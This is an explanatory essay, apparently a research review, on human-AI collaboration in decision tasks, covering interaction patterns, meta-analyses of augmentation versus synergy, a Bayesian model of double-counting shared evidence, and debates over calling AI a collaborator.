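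Delegation can also lead into another pattern. In a study by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), people completed the tasks that the AI assigned to them on their own. In one by Bondi and colleagues (2022), the person received the AI's answer along with the case, and the review labels this both delegation and AI-first assistance. Suppose software reports the clear scans itself and passes the unclear ones to a clinician. A scan that arrives without an answer tells her only that the software had low confidence, whereas one marked "fracture, 55%" also gives her a suggestion, on exactly the cases where the software is least confident. In a study by Van der Waa and colleagues (2021), the person could also object to the AI's allocation and take charge of the decision.

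A correction may change the current answer, improve a later model, or change only the display, as when the highlight disappears from the image but the answer stays at 85%. Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) studied corrections meant for a later model. People labelled short texts by hand after seeing the AI's predictions, and their labels could expose the model's errors and help retrain it.

All three count as user-guided adjustment. But when a clinician's correction changes only the display or a later model, the AI's answer for her current patient stays the same, and the exchange works like AI-first assistance. Of the nine studies that Gomez and colleagues cite under the pattern, four used the feedback only to improve a later model, which leaves five in which people could change the AI's answer to the current case.

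The two versions of the wrist software that both sat at level 4 on the ten-level scale now have different descriptions. The version with "accept" and "reject" buttons offers AI-first assistance. The version that asks for a first reading and accepts corrections combines AI-follow assistance with user-guided adjustment. A hospital could go further and let the software report the clearest scans itself, and put its explanations behind a button. A difficult scan might then go through this sequence:

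1. The software delegates the case to the clinician.
2. The clinician predicts "no fracture".
3. The software predicts "fracture".
4. The clinician requests an explanation, and the software displays one.
5. The clinician modifies it by marking an old break.
6. The software predicts "no fracture".
7. The clinician decides to send the patient home.

Four of the seven patterns appear in this case. For a system like this, a list of the steps is more informative than the name of any single pattern, and a study that reported only "AI-follow assistance" would omit most of what happened.

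### Where the categories came from

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* derived the patterns from 105 published articles. The researchers first read classifications from other fields, including human-robot interaction, data visualisation and educational technology, and compared them with studies they already knew. They used this comparison to draft the blocks. They then recorded the sequence of blocks in each article, without a fixed list of sequences to choose from. They grouped the sequences through discussion, merging similar types and adding new ones where the existing types didn't fit. Once the categories were final, they searched the coded sequences automatically for particular blocks and checked the results by hand.

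This procedure suits a first attempt at a vocabulary because it bases the categories on systems that someone has built and tested. But the categories therefore depend on what researchers had chosen to test by June 2023, when the review's coverage ends. An arrangement common in hospitals but absent from experiments would have no pattern of its own. The review also left out robots and most games, where people and machines often act at the same time. This may be one reason why it put continuous interaction under "Others".

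Two researchers divided the articles between them, and one author then checked the coding for consistency. This check can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would label an article the same way. The difficult cases above suggest they sometimes wouldn't. The review also describes interaction patterns as sequences that occur more often than expected by chance, but its researchers identified them by reading and discussion, without a statistical test.

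Some of the uncertainty comes from the articles. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* acknowledges that some described their interfaces in too little detail to reconstruct the interaction, so the researchers had to interpret them. For instance, an article might report that "participants received the AI's recommendation" without explaining whether it was shown from the start or only after a click. Both are AI-first assistance, but the second is also request-driven. The labels are therefore most reliable where an article includes clear screenshots and a step-by-step procedure.

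### Sorting people by what they did

The review classified the interactions that interfaces allowed, so two people using the same interface always fall under the same pattern. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) instead classified what people did with the AI's suggestions.

In one study, 300 people from TalkLife, an online platform where users support one another with mental health problems, each wrote replies to ten posts from people seeking support. A randomly chosen 139 of them could get help from HAILEY, an AI system that suggests ways to make a reply more empathic. When they clicked a prompt above the text box, HAILEY proposed sentences to insert or replacements for sentences in the draft, each with a button to accept it. Writing a reply isn't a decision task in the usual sense,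 because the writer doesn't choose from a set of options, but the interface closely resembles request-driven assistance.

Sharma and colleagues measured how many of the ten posts each participant consulted HAILEY about, how they used its suggestions, and whether they asked for alternatives. An algorithm grouped participants with similar behaviour into 20 clusters. The researchers merged similar clusters and discarded those with no consistent behaviour, leaving eight. They also excluded 23 people who belonged to more than one cluster.

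Among the remaining 116 participants, about 16% consulted HAILEY for every post, 56% often, 6% once and 22% never. People used its suggestions either directly, by pressing a button to accept one, or indirectly, by taking an idea from one and rewriting it. The paper reports 65% direct use, 18% indirect use and 17% no use. These percentages match 42, 12 and 11 people, so they seem to describe only the 65 participants who consulted HAILEY often. Three people consulted it for every post and always used what it suggested.

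By the review's method, all of these people would have the same pattern, because HAILEY offered each of them the same help.

Sorting people by behaviour is also difficult. Sharma and colleagues counted use as indirect when software scored the participant's changes as more than 95% similar in meaning to the suggested ones. A participant who learned from HAILEY to acknowledge someone's feelings before giving advice, but did so in quite different words, could fall below that threshold. The 23 excluded people also show that someone may use an AI system one way for the first post and another way for the fifth.

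The groups also don't show which behaviour works best, because the study randomised only access to HAILEY, and participants with access chose whether to consult it. Those who never did wrote the least empathic replies, averaging 1.13 on an automated scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.77 for everyone who had access. Sharma and colleagues suggest that consulting HAILEY could have helped them, but people who put less effort into their replies may also have been less inclined to ask for help.

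Behaviour is also hard to interpret without a description of the interface. If a hospital's records show that its clinicians never correct the fracture software, they may agree with its answers, have no time to object, or have no button for corrections on the screen.

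## What counts as collaboration

A list of the steps a clinician and her software took isn't enough to tell whether they collaborated, because people who write about AI use the word in two senses. In the process sense, two parties collaborate if they adjust to each other as they work. In the outcome sense, they collaborate if they do better together than either would alone. Software can be collaborative in one sense and not in the other.

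### Adjusting to each other

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a demanding account of the process sense in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). When two people sing a duet, each tries to respond to what the other intends and does, and knows that the other is trying to do the same. Both are committed to singing the duet and ready to help if the other has difficulty. If they would not help each other, Bratman would say they are singing together but not fully cooperating.

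Gary Klein and colleagues (2004) asked what software would have to do to be a "team player". In their account, the parties to a joint activity agree to work together, can predict and direct each other's actions, and maintain common ground (shared knowledge and assumptions). *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* recommends that each agent also monitor the other's actions, because actions that are right individually can have a bad result together. For example, a hospital might set its fracture software to flag more scans at night, when tired clinicians miss more. A clinician who doesn't know this might also order casts more readily at night, and the two precautions together would put too many patients in casts.

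The wrist software meets few of these conditions. The clinician may learn to predict it, and can direct it if it accepts corrections. But it has made no agreement with her, and it won't detect that she is struggling. Whether any AI system can have intentions or commitments is disputed, and no study of X-ray reading could settle it. Responsiveness is easier to check, because it shows in the sequence of steps. A workable test therefore requires only mutual adjustment, in which each party's contribution changes the other's before the decision is final.

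| Pattern | Can the AI's contribution change the person's? | Can the person's contribution change the AI's? | Mutual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | Yes, she may decide differently after seeing the answer | No | No |
| AI-follow assistance | Yes, she may revise her first reading | No, the software ignores her reading | No |
| Secondary assistance | Yes, she may use the bone density estimate | No | No |
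| Request-driven assistance | Yes, once she asks | No, her request affects only whether the answer appears | No |
| AI-guided dialogue | Yes, its questions affect what she looks for and reports | Yes, her replies affect its answer | Yes |
| User-guided adjustment | Yes, she responds to its answer | Yes, if her correction changes the answer for this patient | Yes, on that condition |
| Delegation | No, whoever has the case works alone | No | No |

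Only AI-guided dialogue and user-guided adjustment can count as collaboration. AI-follow assistance does not, because the software's answer does not depend on the user's. It may look like a conversation when a clinician gives her reading and the software then gives its own, but the software would return "fracture, 85%" whatever she had entered. A system that combines AI-follow assistance with corrections does count, because of the corrections.

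The table describes what interfaces offer, which may differ from what people do with them. The test is also easy to pass, since a single correction is enough.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, describes a slower kind of adjustment called co-adaptation, in which repeated use changes both the person's understanding of the AI and the AI's model of the person's goals. A hospital that retrained its software every month on clinicians' corrections might achieve some of this, but the changes would come too late to help the patient being treated when a correction was made.

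### Doing better together

The outcome sense needs a baseline, and there are two candidates. Augmentation means the person does better with the AI than alone. Synergy means the two together do better than either does alone. In the invented example of 200 wrist scans, the clinician was right on 120 alone and on 125 with the AI's help, which is augmentation. But the AI alone was right on 140, so there was no synergy. The hospital would have made 15 fewer errors by following the AI alone.

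Many studies measure only augmentation. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) accept this as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But they argue that people who talk about the potential of combining humans and AI usually mean synergy, since without it they could just use whichever is better alone. A hospital, for example, would have to test both to know which is better.

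In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Schleiger, Mason and colleagues (2023) looked for applications in which a person and an AI achieved more together than either could alone. The two had to interact over a period, responding to changes in the task and in each other, so a single question and answer was not enough. They also had to share an objective and merge their work into one output, which excluded a simple division of labour.

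The search returned 1,250 documents published from 2012 to 2021. After removing duplicates and screening abstracts, the researchers assessed the remaining 470 in detail and kept only 19. These described 16 applications, most of them prototypes. Eight were creative systems, including a Sony program that suggests melodies to composers and a robot that adds to a designer's sketches. Neither helps a person reach a decision about a case, such as a diagnosis.

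The review searched documents rather than sampling workplaces, so its count of sixteen applications from 1,250 documents can't be used as a rate for AI systems in use. The search also ended before ChatGPT appeared. The standard for outcomes may even have been lenient. For several of the creative systems, the review describes an aim, such as inspiring the designer, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison with the designer and the AI each working alone.

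### Synergy without any exchange

A human-AI pair can have synergy and still fail the process test. Suppose 100 of the 200 wrist scans are of adults and 100 are of children, and the AI system was trained mostly on scans of adults.

| Who reads the scans | Right on 100 adults | Right on 100 children | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85 | 55 | 140 |
| Clinician alone | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| AI reads adults, clinician reads children | 85 | 65 | 150 |

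If the hospital sends the adults' scans to the AI and the children's to the clinician, the pair gets 150 right, ten more than the AI alone. Neither sees the other's answer. The gain comes entirely from how the hospital divides the scans, which works because the hospital knows where each reader is stronger. Schleiger and colleagues would not count this as collaborative intelligence, even though the pair would make more correct diagnoses than either reader alone.

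### What experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, pooling the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments in 74 papers. Many tested more than one condition, which gave 370 effects in all.

Experiments score performance in different units, such as the percentage of right answers or the size of an error. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to a measure called Hedges' g:

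g = small-sample correction × (pair's average − baseline's average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose clinicians average 125 right answers with the software and 120 without it, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference is half a standard deviation, or 0.5. With 20 clinicians in each group, the correction reduces this to 0.49. A positive g means the pair did better than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

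On average, the human-AI pairs showed augmentation, meaning that they did better than people alone (g = 0.64). They did not show synergy, because on average they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Results varied greatly between experiments, so Vaccaro and colleagues looked for moderators, which are features of a study associated with larger or smaller effects. Task type was one moderator. Synergy was −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose among a finite set of options, and 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing or making images. The confidence interval for the 34 creation effects runs from −0.09 to 0.48, which includes zero, although Tong describes the result as positive synergy in content creation. The evidence that creation tasks do better than decision tasks is stronger than the evidence that creation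 tasks produce synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks include routine parts that an AI can fill in while the person supplies the ideas. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. In the wrist example, the clinician and the software both diagnose the fracture, so half the work is duplicated and the clinician still has to judge which diagnosis is better.

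Relative skill made a larger difference. When people alone were better than the AI alone, synergy was positive, at 0.46. When the AI was better, synergy was −0.54, but augmentation was large, at 0.74. A person less skilled than the AI has much to gain from using it, but is also likely to replace some of its right answers with wrong ones.

### An experiment where the pair fell in between

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Participants saw a hotel review and an AI's prediction of whether it was fake. Some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on reviews of that kind. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews, the AI alone on 73%, and people with the AI on 69%.

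The AI's help raised participants' accuracy by 14 percentage points to 69%, but the AI alone scored 73%. Participants could improve on the AI only by correcting some of its 27 wrong answers in every 100 reviews, and they could also overturn its right answers. For every 100 reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

In the same experiment, participants from the same pool used the same interface to identify birds. The AI was again right on 73% of images, but this time people alone were right on 81% and people working with the AI on 90%. Those working with the AI must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 images.

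Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that a suggested species has the wrong beak, whereas someone who can't recognise a fake review has little to check the AI's answer against. The two tasks also differ in other ways, but the hypothesis suggests why a human check may help least where the AI is much better at the task than the person checking it.

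### The same comparison for generative AI

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative, meaning they did not produce text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examines generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new studies appear. As of 26 October 2026, the results cover 1,955 effects from 420 papers.

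| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation, g (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy, g (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, yet both found augmentation without synergy. They do not show that synergy has fallen, because the confidence intervals overlap and the selection rules differ. The 2024 analysis included only experiments that also tested the AI alone. The update did not require this, so its synergy figure depends on fewer than a tenth of its effects, from 54 experiments that may not resemble the rest. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the figure shrank but stayed negative, at −0.20.

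The augmentation figure may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish small studies only if the results are impressive. One statistical check for missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule them out.

The update also found more augmentation and more synergy in experiments with some division of labour, for example where the person and the AI handled different subtasks. The p-value for synergy was 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if there were no real difference. In the 2024 analysis, division of labour had made no significant difference, but only three experiments had assigned subtasks in advance. Even if the link is real, division of labour is not enough for collaboration in the process sense, and Schleiger and colleagues did not count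 its simple form as collaboration.

The link is weak evidence, however. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features and did not correct for the number of tests. In 20 independent tests of features that made no difference, about one p-value should fall below 0.05 by chance. They also examined each feature separately, although features occur together. For example, experiments that divide the work might also recruit more skilled participants, and that skill could account for the result. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and want controlled experiments to test the possibilities the analyses raise.

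Such links can be unstable. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with greater augmentation in the update. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and with negative synergy when they did not. A clinician who finds out which casts were unnecessary can learn which of the software's explanations to believe. This is also a comparison between studies, so testing it would require an experiment that varies the feedback.

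Automation adds another source of error. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had a second AI agent, using a different company's model, review 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if the second agent missed nothing, finding no such errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. Both agents could also make the same mistake, which this comparison would not reveal.

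### Why shared information can cause losses

It may seem odd that a person can do worse after receiving useful information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain this with a mathematical model. It divides the effect of AI assistance into two parts:

change in performance = value of what the AI adds − cost of using it badly

A person does better alone if using the AI does more harm than good. The paper's main example is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence.

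Amin and colleagues give figures for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is still only 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%. If the AI's flag merely repeats what the doctor has already seen, the probability stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the two flags as independent believes it is 83.1%.

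The full model concerns the estimate of a quantity, such as the size of a tumour. There is a pool of clues, of which the person has some and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each source also has a precision, which is higher when its estimates fall closer to the truth. Let b be the precision of background knowledge, h that of the person's own evidence and a that of the AI's, and let T = b + h + a. The expected squared errors are:

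- person alone: 1 / (b + h)
- AI alone: 1 / (b + a)
- person who double-counts the shared clues: 1 / T + 2λa / T²

The table applies the model to three invented cases, with b and h both set to 1. The last column shows the result for an ideal person who correctly accounts for the overlap. Lower numbers are better.

| AI's precision (a) | Overlap (λ) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double-counting | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
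|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.335 | 0.331 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.528 | 0.493 |

When only a fifth of the AI's clues are familiar to the person, double-counting does little harm and there is synergy. When the overlap rises to three fifths, the pair's performance falls between the person's and the AI's, as it did with the hotel reviews. A weak AI system that mostly repeats what the person knows makes her perform worse than she did alone. In the model, this can happen only when the overlap exceeds one half. The ideal person never does worse for receiving the AI's information, so overlap does harm only in combination with double-counting.

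If people continue to double-count, the model predicts that beyond some level of capability, the AI will do better alone than with a person. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and helping people recognise which of the AI's information is new to them. For instance, the wrist software might show the clinician that its answer depends on a line she has already marked.

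The model is theoretical, and the paper does not measure overlap in any real task. The model also assumes that people know how precise each source is. Real pairs can lose accuracy for other reasons, such as distrust of an AI system that is usually right. The hotel experiment fits the model's predictions, but the reported accuracies do not show that the participants double-counted.

The model suggests one way a long exchange could lower accuracy. Suppose the doctor asks the AI to reconsider, and it flags the patient again on the same evidence. If she counts this as a third independent flag, her estimate rises from 83.1% to 99.7%, while the true probability stays at 6.5%. Amin and colleagues model a single recommendation, so this example extends their reasoning to a case they did not analyse. An exchange helps if it adds new information, as when the clinician tells the software about an old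 break, but repeating shared evidence may increase her confidence without improving her accuracy.

### The objection that AI is a tool

Some researchers think "collaboration" is the wrong word no matter how well a human and an AI perform together. Tong traces the disagreement to J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described computers as part of a system for extending human abilities.

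Shneiderman sides with Engelbart. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from one of his books, he objects that human teammates and collaborators are very different from computers. He asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate they promise, or whether users will feel deceived and disappointed. He prefers the term "tele-bots", which suggests devices under human control.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that collaboration assumes parties who are, or behave as if they were, of similar status. Because an AI system is a commercial product that someone designed, respect for human dignity and the principle of transparency may require a sharp distinction between real peers and false ones.

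In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) points out that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer collaboration, but his main concern is who gets the credit. To collaborate literally means to labour together, and much of the labour in an AI system comes from people who labelled its training data, often for low pay in poorer countries. Some of them are experts, including radiologists. A hospital that calls its fracture software the clinician's collaborator credits the software with judgements that came partly from those people. Sarkar concludes that human-AI collaboration is a disguised form of collaboration between humans.

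He accepts that people use the metaphor with good intentions, as an alternative to the prospect of machines replacing workers. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) goes further and keeps the word, but rejects the equality it can imply. The paper describes a person working with an AI assistant that does not carry its work over between sessions. At the end of one session, the assistant wrote an opening sentence for the next, and the person used it to open the next three. The assistant's limitation created extra work, and the assistant then shaped how the person did that work. The paper keeps the vocabulary of collaboration because, it argues, researchers can see this division of labour only if they examine the interaction as work.

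This reply answers part of the objection. Mutual adjustment doesn't require equal status, so someone can call an exchange collaborative without claiming that the software is a peer. The reply also distinguishes the fracture software from a hammer, which doesn't change its contribution when the carpenter learns something new. But passing the test of mutual adjustment can't show that an AI system is more than a tool, because a spreadsheet would pass too. An accountant changes a figure, the spreadsheet recalculates the total, and she revises her budget.

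*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the term human-AI "combination", which implies less about the two parties than "collaboration" does. The term avoids suggesting that the AI is a colleague who shares responsibility with the clinician, but it gives no credit to the radiologists who labelled the scans. Sarkar accepts that changing the terminology won't solve all the problems he describes, but he thinks researchers can stop some of the harm by recognising the people whose work the AI reproduces.

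## How common each pattern is in published research

If collaboration requires mutual adjustment, only two of the seven patterns can qualify: AI-guided dialogue and user-guided adjustment. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, the review that defined the patterns, gives the fullest count of how often researchers have tested each one.

### How the review chose its studies

Gomez and colleagues searched five databases for studies published between 2013 and June 2023. The ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Compendex and Scopus gave them wide coverage of research on people and computers. They added PubMed to capture medical studies.

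The search returned 3,770 records, of which 358 were duplicates. The researchers rejected 2,893 of the rest based on their titles and abstracts, and another 363 after reading the full text. After a closer reading, they excluded 51 more because participants did not make a real decision with an AI system's help. That left 105 articles, about 3% of the distinct records.

To qualify, an article had to be peer reviewed and at least eight pages long, report a user study, and show the interface used in it. The researchers excluded robots because a physical body allows further kinds of interaction, and games because they are more complex and constrain players less. They also excluded studies in which people judged the AI's advice but made no decisions.

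These rules could bias the counts in either direction. Leaving out games probably removed some two-way exchanges, because players and software often respond to each other continuously. But the search terms also covered interaction design, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed relevant work that never mentions it. Articles that simply show people an AI's answer may fall into this group. If the search missed many of them, one-way assistance is even more common in the wider literature than in their sample.

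### The counts

The count is of sequences of steps that participants could go through with the AI, and the 105 articles contained 131 of them. An experiment that compares AI-first with AI-follow assistance contributes two sequences.

| Pattern | Sequences | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | 67 | 51% |
| AI-follow assistance | 28 | 21% |
| Request-driven assistance | 25 | 19% |
| Secondary assistance | 16 | 12% |
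| User-guided adjustment | 9 | 7% |
| Delegation | 9 | 7% |
| AI-guided dialogue | 6 | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one sequence can have several labels, as when AI-first assistance appears only on request.

Adding the shares of several patterns therefore gives the maximum share of sequences they could cover together. AI-guided dialogue and user-guided adjustment have 15 labels in total, so they cover at most 15 of the 131 sequences, or about 11%. If every dialogue also let people adjust the AI's answer, the two patterns would cover only nine sequences, or 7%.

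The 11% figure overstates how common mutual adjustment is, because four of the nine cases of user-guided adjustment only improved a later model. Without those four, at most 11 sequences remain, or 8%. A few arrangements that fit none of the seven patterns might also count as mutual adjustment, such as ones where the person and the AI interact continuously.

In 81% of AI-first sequences and 68% of AI-follow sequences, the AI added something to its answer, such as an explanation or a confidence value. Researchers have thus tested far more ways for an AI system to give people extra information than for people to give it input that changes its answer.

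### Differences between fields

The 105 articles used 108 decision tasks, because some articles used more than one. Of these tasks, 26 were in healthcare, 15 in finance and business, and 6 in law and civic life. Another 20 were generic tasks, which take people little effort and mostly serve as standard tests of AI systems.

| | Healthcare | Finance and business | Law and civic life |
|---|---|---|---|
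| Decision tasks | 26 | 15 | 6 |
| AI-first assistance | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| AI-follow assistance | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Request-driven assistance | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Secondary assistance | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| User-guided adjustment | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Delegation | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| AI-guided dialogue | 1 | 2 | 0 |

AI-first assistance was the most common pattern in all three fields. Only healthcare had examples of all seven patterns, but it also had the most tasks and so the most opportunities for a rare pattern to appear. The legal figures cover only six tasks, so they support few conclusions. User-guided adjustment appeared in two legal sequences, but a single extra study could change how common it seems.

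Secondary assistance seems to be associated with expertise. Of its 16 sequences, seven were in healthcare and 11 involved tasks that required expert knowledge. A clinician can work out what a bone density estimate implies about a fracture, but most other people would need someone to tell them. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that the pattern can suit experts, and say it is unclear which pattern suits everyone else.

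Healthcare accounts for almost a quarter of the tasks, partly because PubMed was the only specialist database the researchers searched. Gomez and colleagues warn that adding databases for other fields might change the frequencies.

Participants were often not specialists, even in fields with specialist tasks. Studies used non-experts for 60 of the 108 tasks (56%). Many studies also simulated the AI instead of using a working system. The review lists 39 simulated systems, 34 deep learning systems and 35 systems based on simpler models. The simulated share is 36% of these 108 systems, or 37% if calculated from 105 articles, as in the review.

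Researchers can simulate an AI system by writing its answers in advance or by having a hidden person play its part, a method called Wizard of Oz. A hidden person can respond to any correction a user makes, but researchers who use prepared answers have to anticipate each correction and write a reply to it. Simulation may therefore have made one-way patterns easier to test. This is a guess, because the review does not report which patterns the simulated systems followed.

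### The argument that collaboration is "not very collaborative yet"

The title of the review is a claim about human-AI collaboration in general. Gomez and colleagues don't set out the argument in steps, but it seems to need three premises:

1. Collaboration requires a two-way exchange.
2. Most of the sequences in the review lack one.
3. These sequences are typical of how people and AI systems make decisions together.

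Collaboration requires a two-way exchange if it means adjusting to each other. But Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, use the word for any arrangement in which people and AI systems jointly contribute to a healthcare task. By that definition, a clinician collaborates with software when she checks and signs a report it drafted. Almost every sequence in the count would then be collaborative, and the review's title would be false. If collaboration instead means doing better together than either would alone, the counts can't show which patterns are collaborative, because the review did not compare how well they worked.

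For the same reason, "not very collaborative" is not necessarily a criticism. Gomez and colleagues caution against adding interactivity that does not improve results. One accurate answer may serve a clinician with a full waiting room better than a conversation. The word "yet" implies that the field should become more collaborative, a claim that would need evidence about outcomes.

The evidence is strong that most sequences lack a two-way exchange. Gomez and colleagues group the patterns slightly differently from the test of whether the person and the AI adjust to each other. They describe the person's role in AI-first, AI-follow and secondary assistance as limited to supervising the AI's predictions, and they count request-driven assistance among the more dynamic patterns, alongside AI-guided dialogue and user-guided adjustment. Those three patterns still cover at most 40 sequences, or 31%,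 and a request usually affects only whether the AI's answer appears.

Coding errors are unlikely to reverse the finding. The researchers would have to have missed at least 51 cases for a majority of the sequences to include dialogue or adjustment. Actual two-way exchanges may be even rarer, because a button for correcting the AI counts even if nobody presses it.

The patterns that are common in published research may not be typical of practice, because researchers choose a pattern partly for what it lets them measure. Gomez and colleagues attribute the popularity of AI-first assistance to how easily it shows the effect of adding AI. They say AI-follow assistance is popular because researchers want to separate the AI's influence from the person's own view. Two-way exchange makes both effects harder to measure. If 50 clinicians can each correct the software, it may end up giving them 50 different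 answers for the same scan, and the experimenter can no longer measure the effect of a single AI answer. Hospitals buying software don't have this reason to avoid letting clinicians correct it.

The breakdown by field gives this explanation only mixed support. On artificial tasks, which researchers invent for an experiment, AI-follow assistance was slightly more common than AI-first (8 sequences to 7), as expected if researchers wanted a judgement from both before and after the advice. AI-first was more common in healthcare (14 to 4), but also on generic tasks (21 to 2), where researchers have nearly as much freedom to choose the procedure as on artificial ones.

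Most experiments in the review ended once the participant had decided, so unlike in practice, nobody had to live with the consequences. A clinician who will see the patient again next week has more reason to question the software than a volunteer who will never learn whether the diagnosis was right. The review also covers only published studies, so it leaves out systems that companies build and sell without publishing a user study.

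Finally, the search ended in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, so few studies of large language models could have been run, reviewed and published by then. These models accept corrections and follow-up questions in ordinary language. For example, a clinician can type "that line is an old break" even if the interface has no button for that correction.

There are now enough studies of clinicians working with large language models for a meta-analysis. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Their estimate of the effect on clinicians' time, for instance, comes from only three studies. Clinicians can also use a conversational interface without having a conversation, by asking one question and copying the answer. The share of systems that allow two-way exchange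 has probably risen since 2023, perhaps by more than the share of decisions that involve it.

The counts therefore support a narrower claim than the title makes. Up to mid-2023, published experiments on AI-assisted decisions mostly tested systems that gave advice without responding to what the person thought of it.

### What later reviews add

More recent reviews cover newer studies, but they sort them by other features, so none of them updates the count.

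Strong and colleagues narrowed 17,463 records to 140 healthcare studies published between January 2015 and 27 October 2025. They group human-AI collaboration into three broad modes, in which the AI acts as an assistant or second reader, sorts cases and allocates work, or proposes an output that a person verifies. They use the modes for orientation and don't count how many studies fall into each.

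The assistant mode also includes both AI-first and AI-follow assistance, because an AI acting as a second reader may give its answer only after the clinician has finished her own reading. Counting the three modes would therefore not show whether AI-follow assistance had become more common.

Strong and colleagues do count studies by kind of work. Of the 140 studies, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, 26 concerned treatment decisions and planning, 20 concerned screening and triage, and 11 concerned administration and documentation. Some studies fell into more than one group. In all 11 administrative studies, the AI produced a suggestion or draft that someone had to check and sign off. In one, specialists treated the software's medical codes as a "rough draft" and corrected them.

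If a specialist deletes a wrong code from an AI's draft and the software does nothing in response, the edit changes only the document and isn't user-guided adjustment. Strong and colleagues place such work closer to dividing up a task than to shared clinical judgement. They also point out that checking drafts can create work that measures of speed don't capture.

Of the 88 diagnostic studies, 67 compared clinicians working alone with clinicians using AI. In 42 of those 67, several readers or the same readers interpreted cases with and without AI. Such designs isolate the AI's effect well, but only 11 of all 140 studies focused on how an organisation put a system into use. More than two years after Gomez and colleagues ended their search, healthcare researchers still knew much more about AI use in controlled comparisons than in daily work.

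Strong and colleagues classify the results of 121 of the 140 studies (86%) as positive. They caution against treating this as a measure of how well human-AI collaboration works, since "positive" could mean better diagnoses, faster work or merely that users liked the system. The review also did not compare results by the order of steps, so the figure is not evidence for any one pattern. Only 11 of the 140 studies proposed making ways to contest or override the AI part of routine use.

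*A scoping review of human-AI collaboration patterns and task divisions in healthcare applications* (You and Li, 2026) looks more directly at how doctors and AI systems divide their work. According to Woolley and colleagues, You and Li reviewed 85 publications and found that the form of collaboration varied with how risky and how automated the clinical task was, and that there was a clear division of labour between doctors and AI.

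If the pattern depends on the task, any overall percentage depends on which tasks a review includes. Suppose software clears most routine scans by itself but only advises on suspected cancers. A review with many studies of routine scans would find more delegation and less advice than one with many studies of cancer, even if both described the same hospitals accurately. The 51% for AI-first assistance is in this sense an average over the mix of tasks in the studies Gomez and colleagues found. A clear division of labour also doesn't imply that the person and the AI adjust to each other.

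Outside healthcare, *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies of disaster management. Its four "patterns" are closer to purposes: decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. Two systems with the same purpose can involve quite different exchanges between people and AI.

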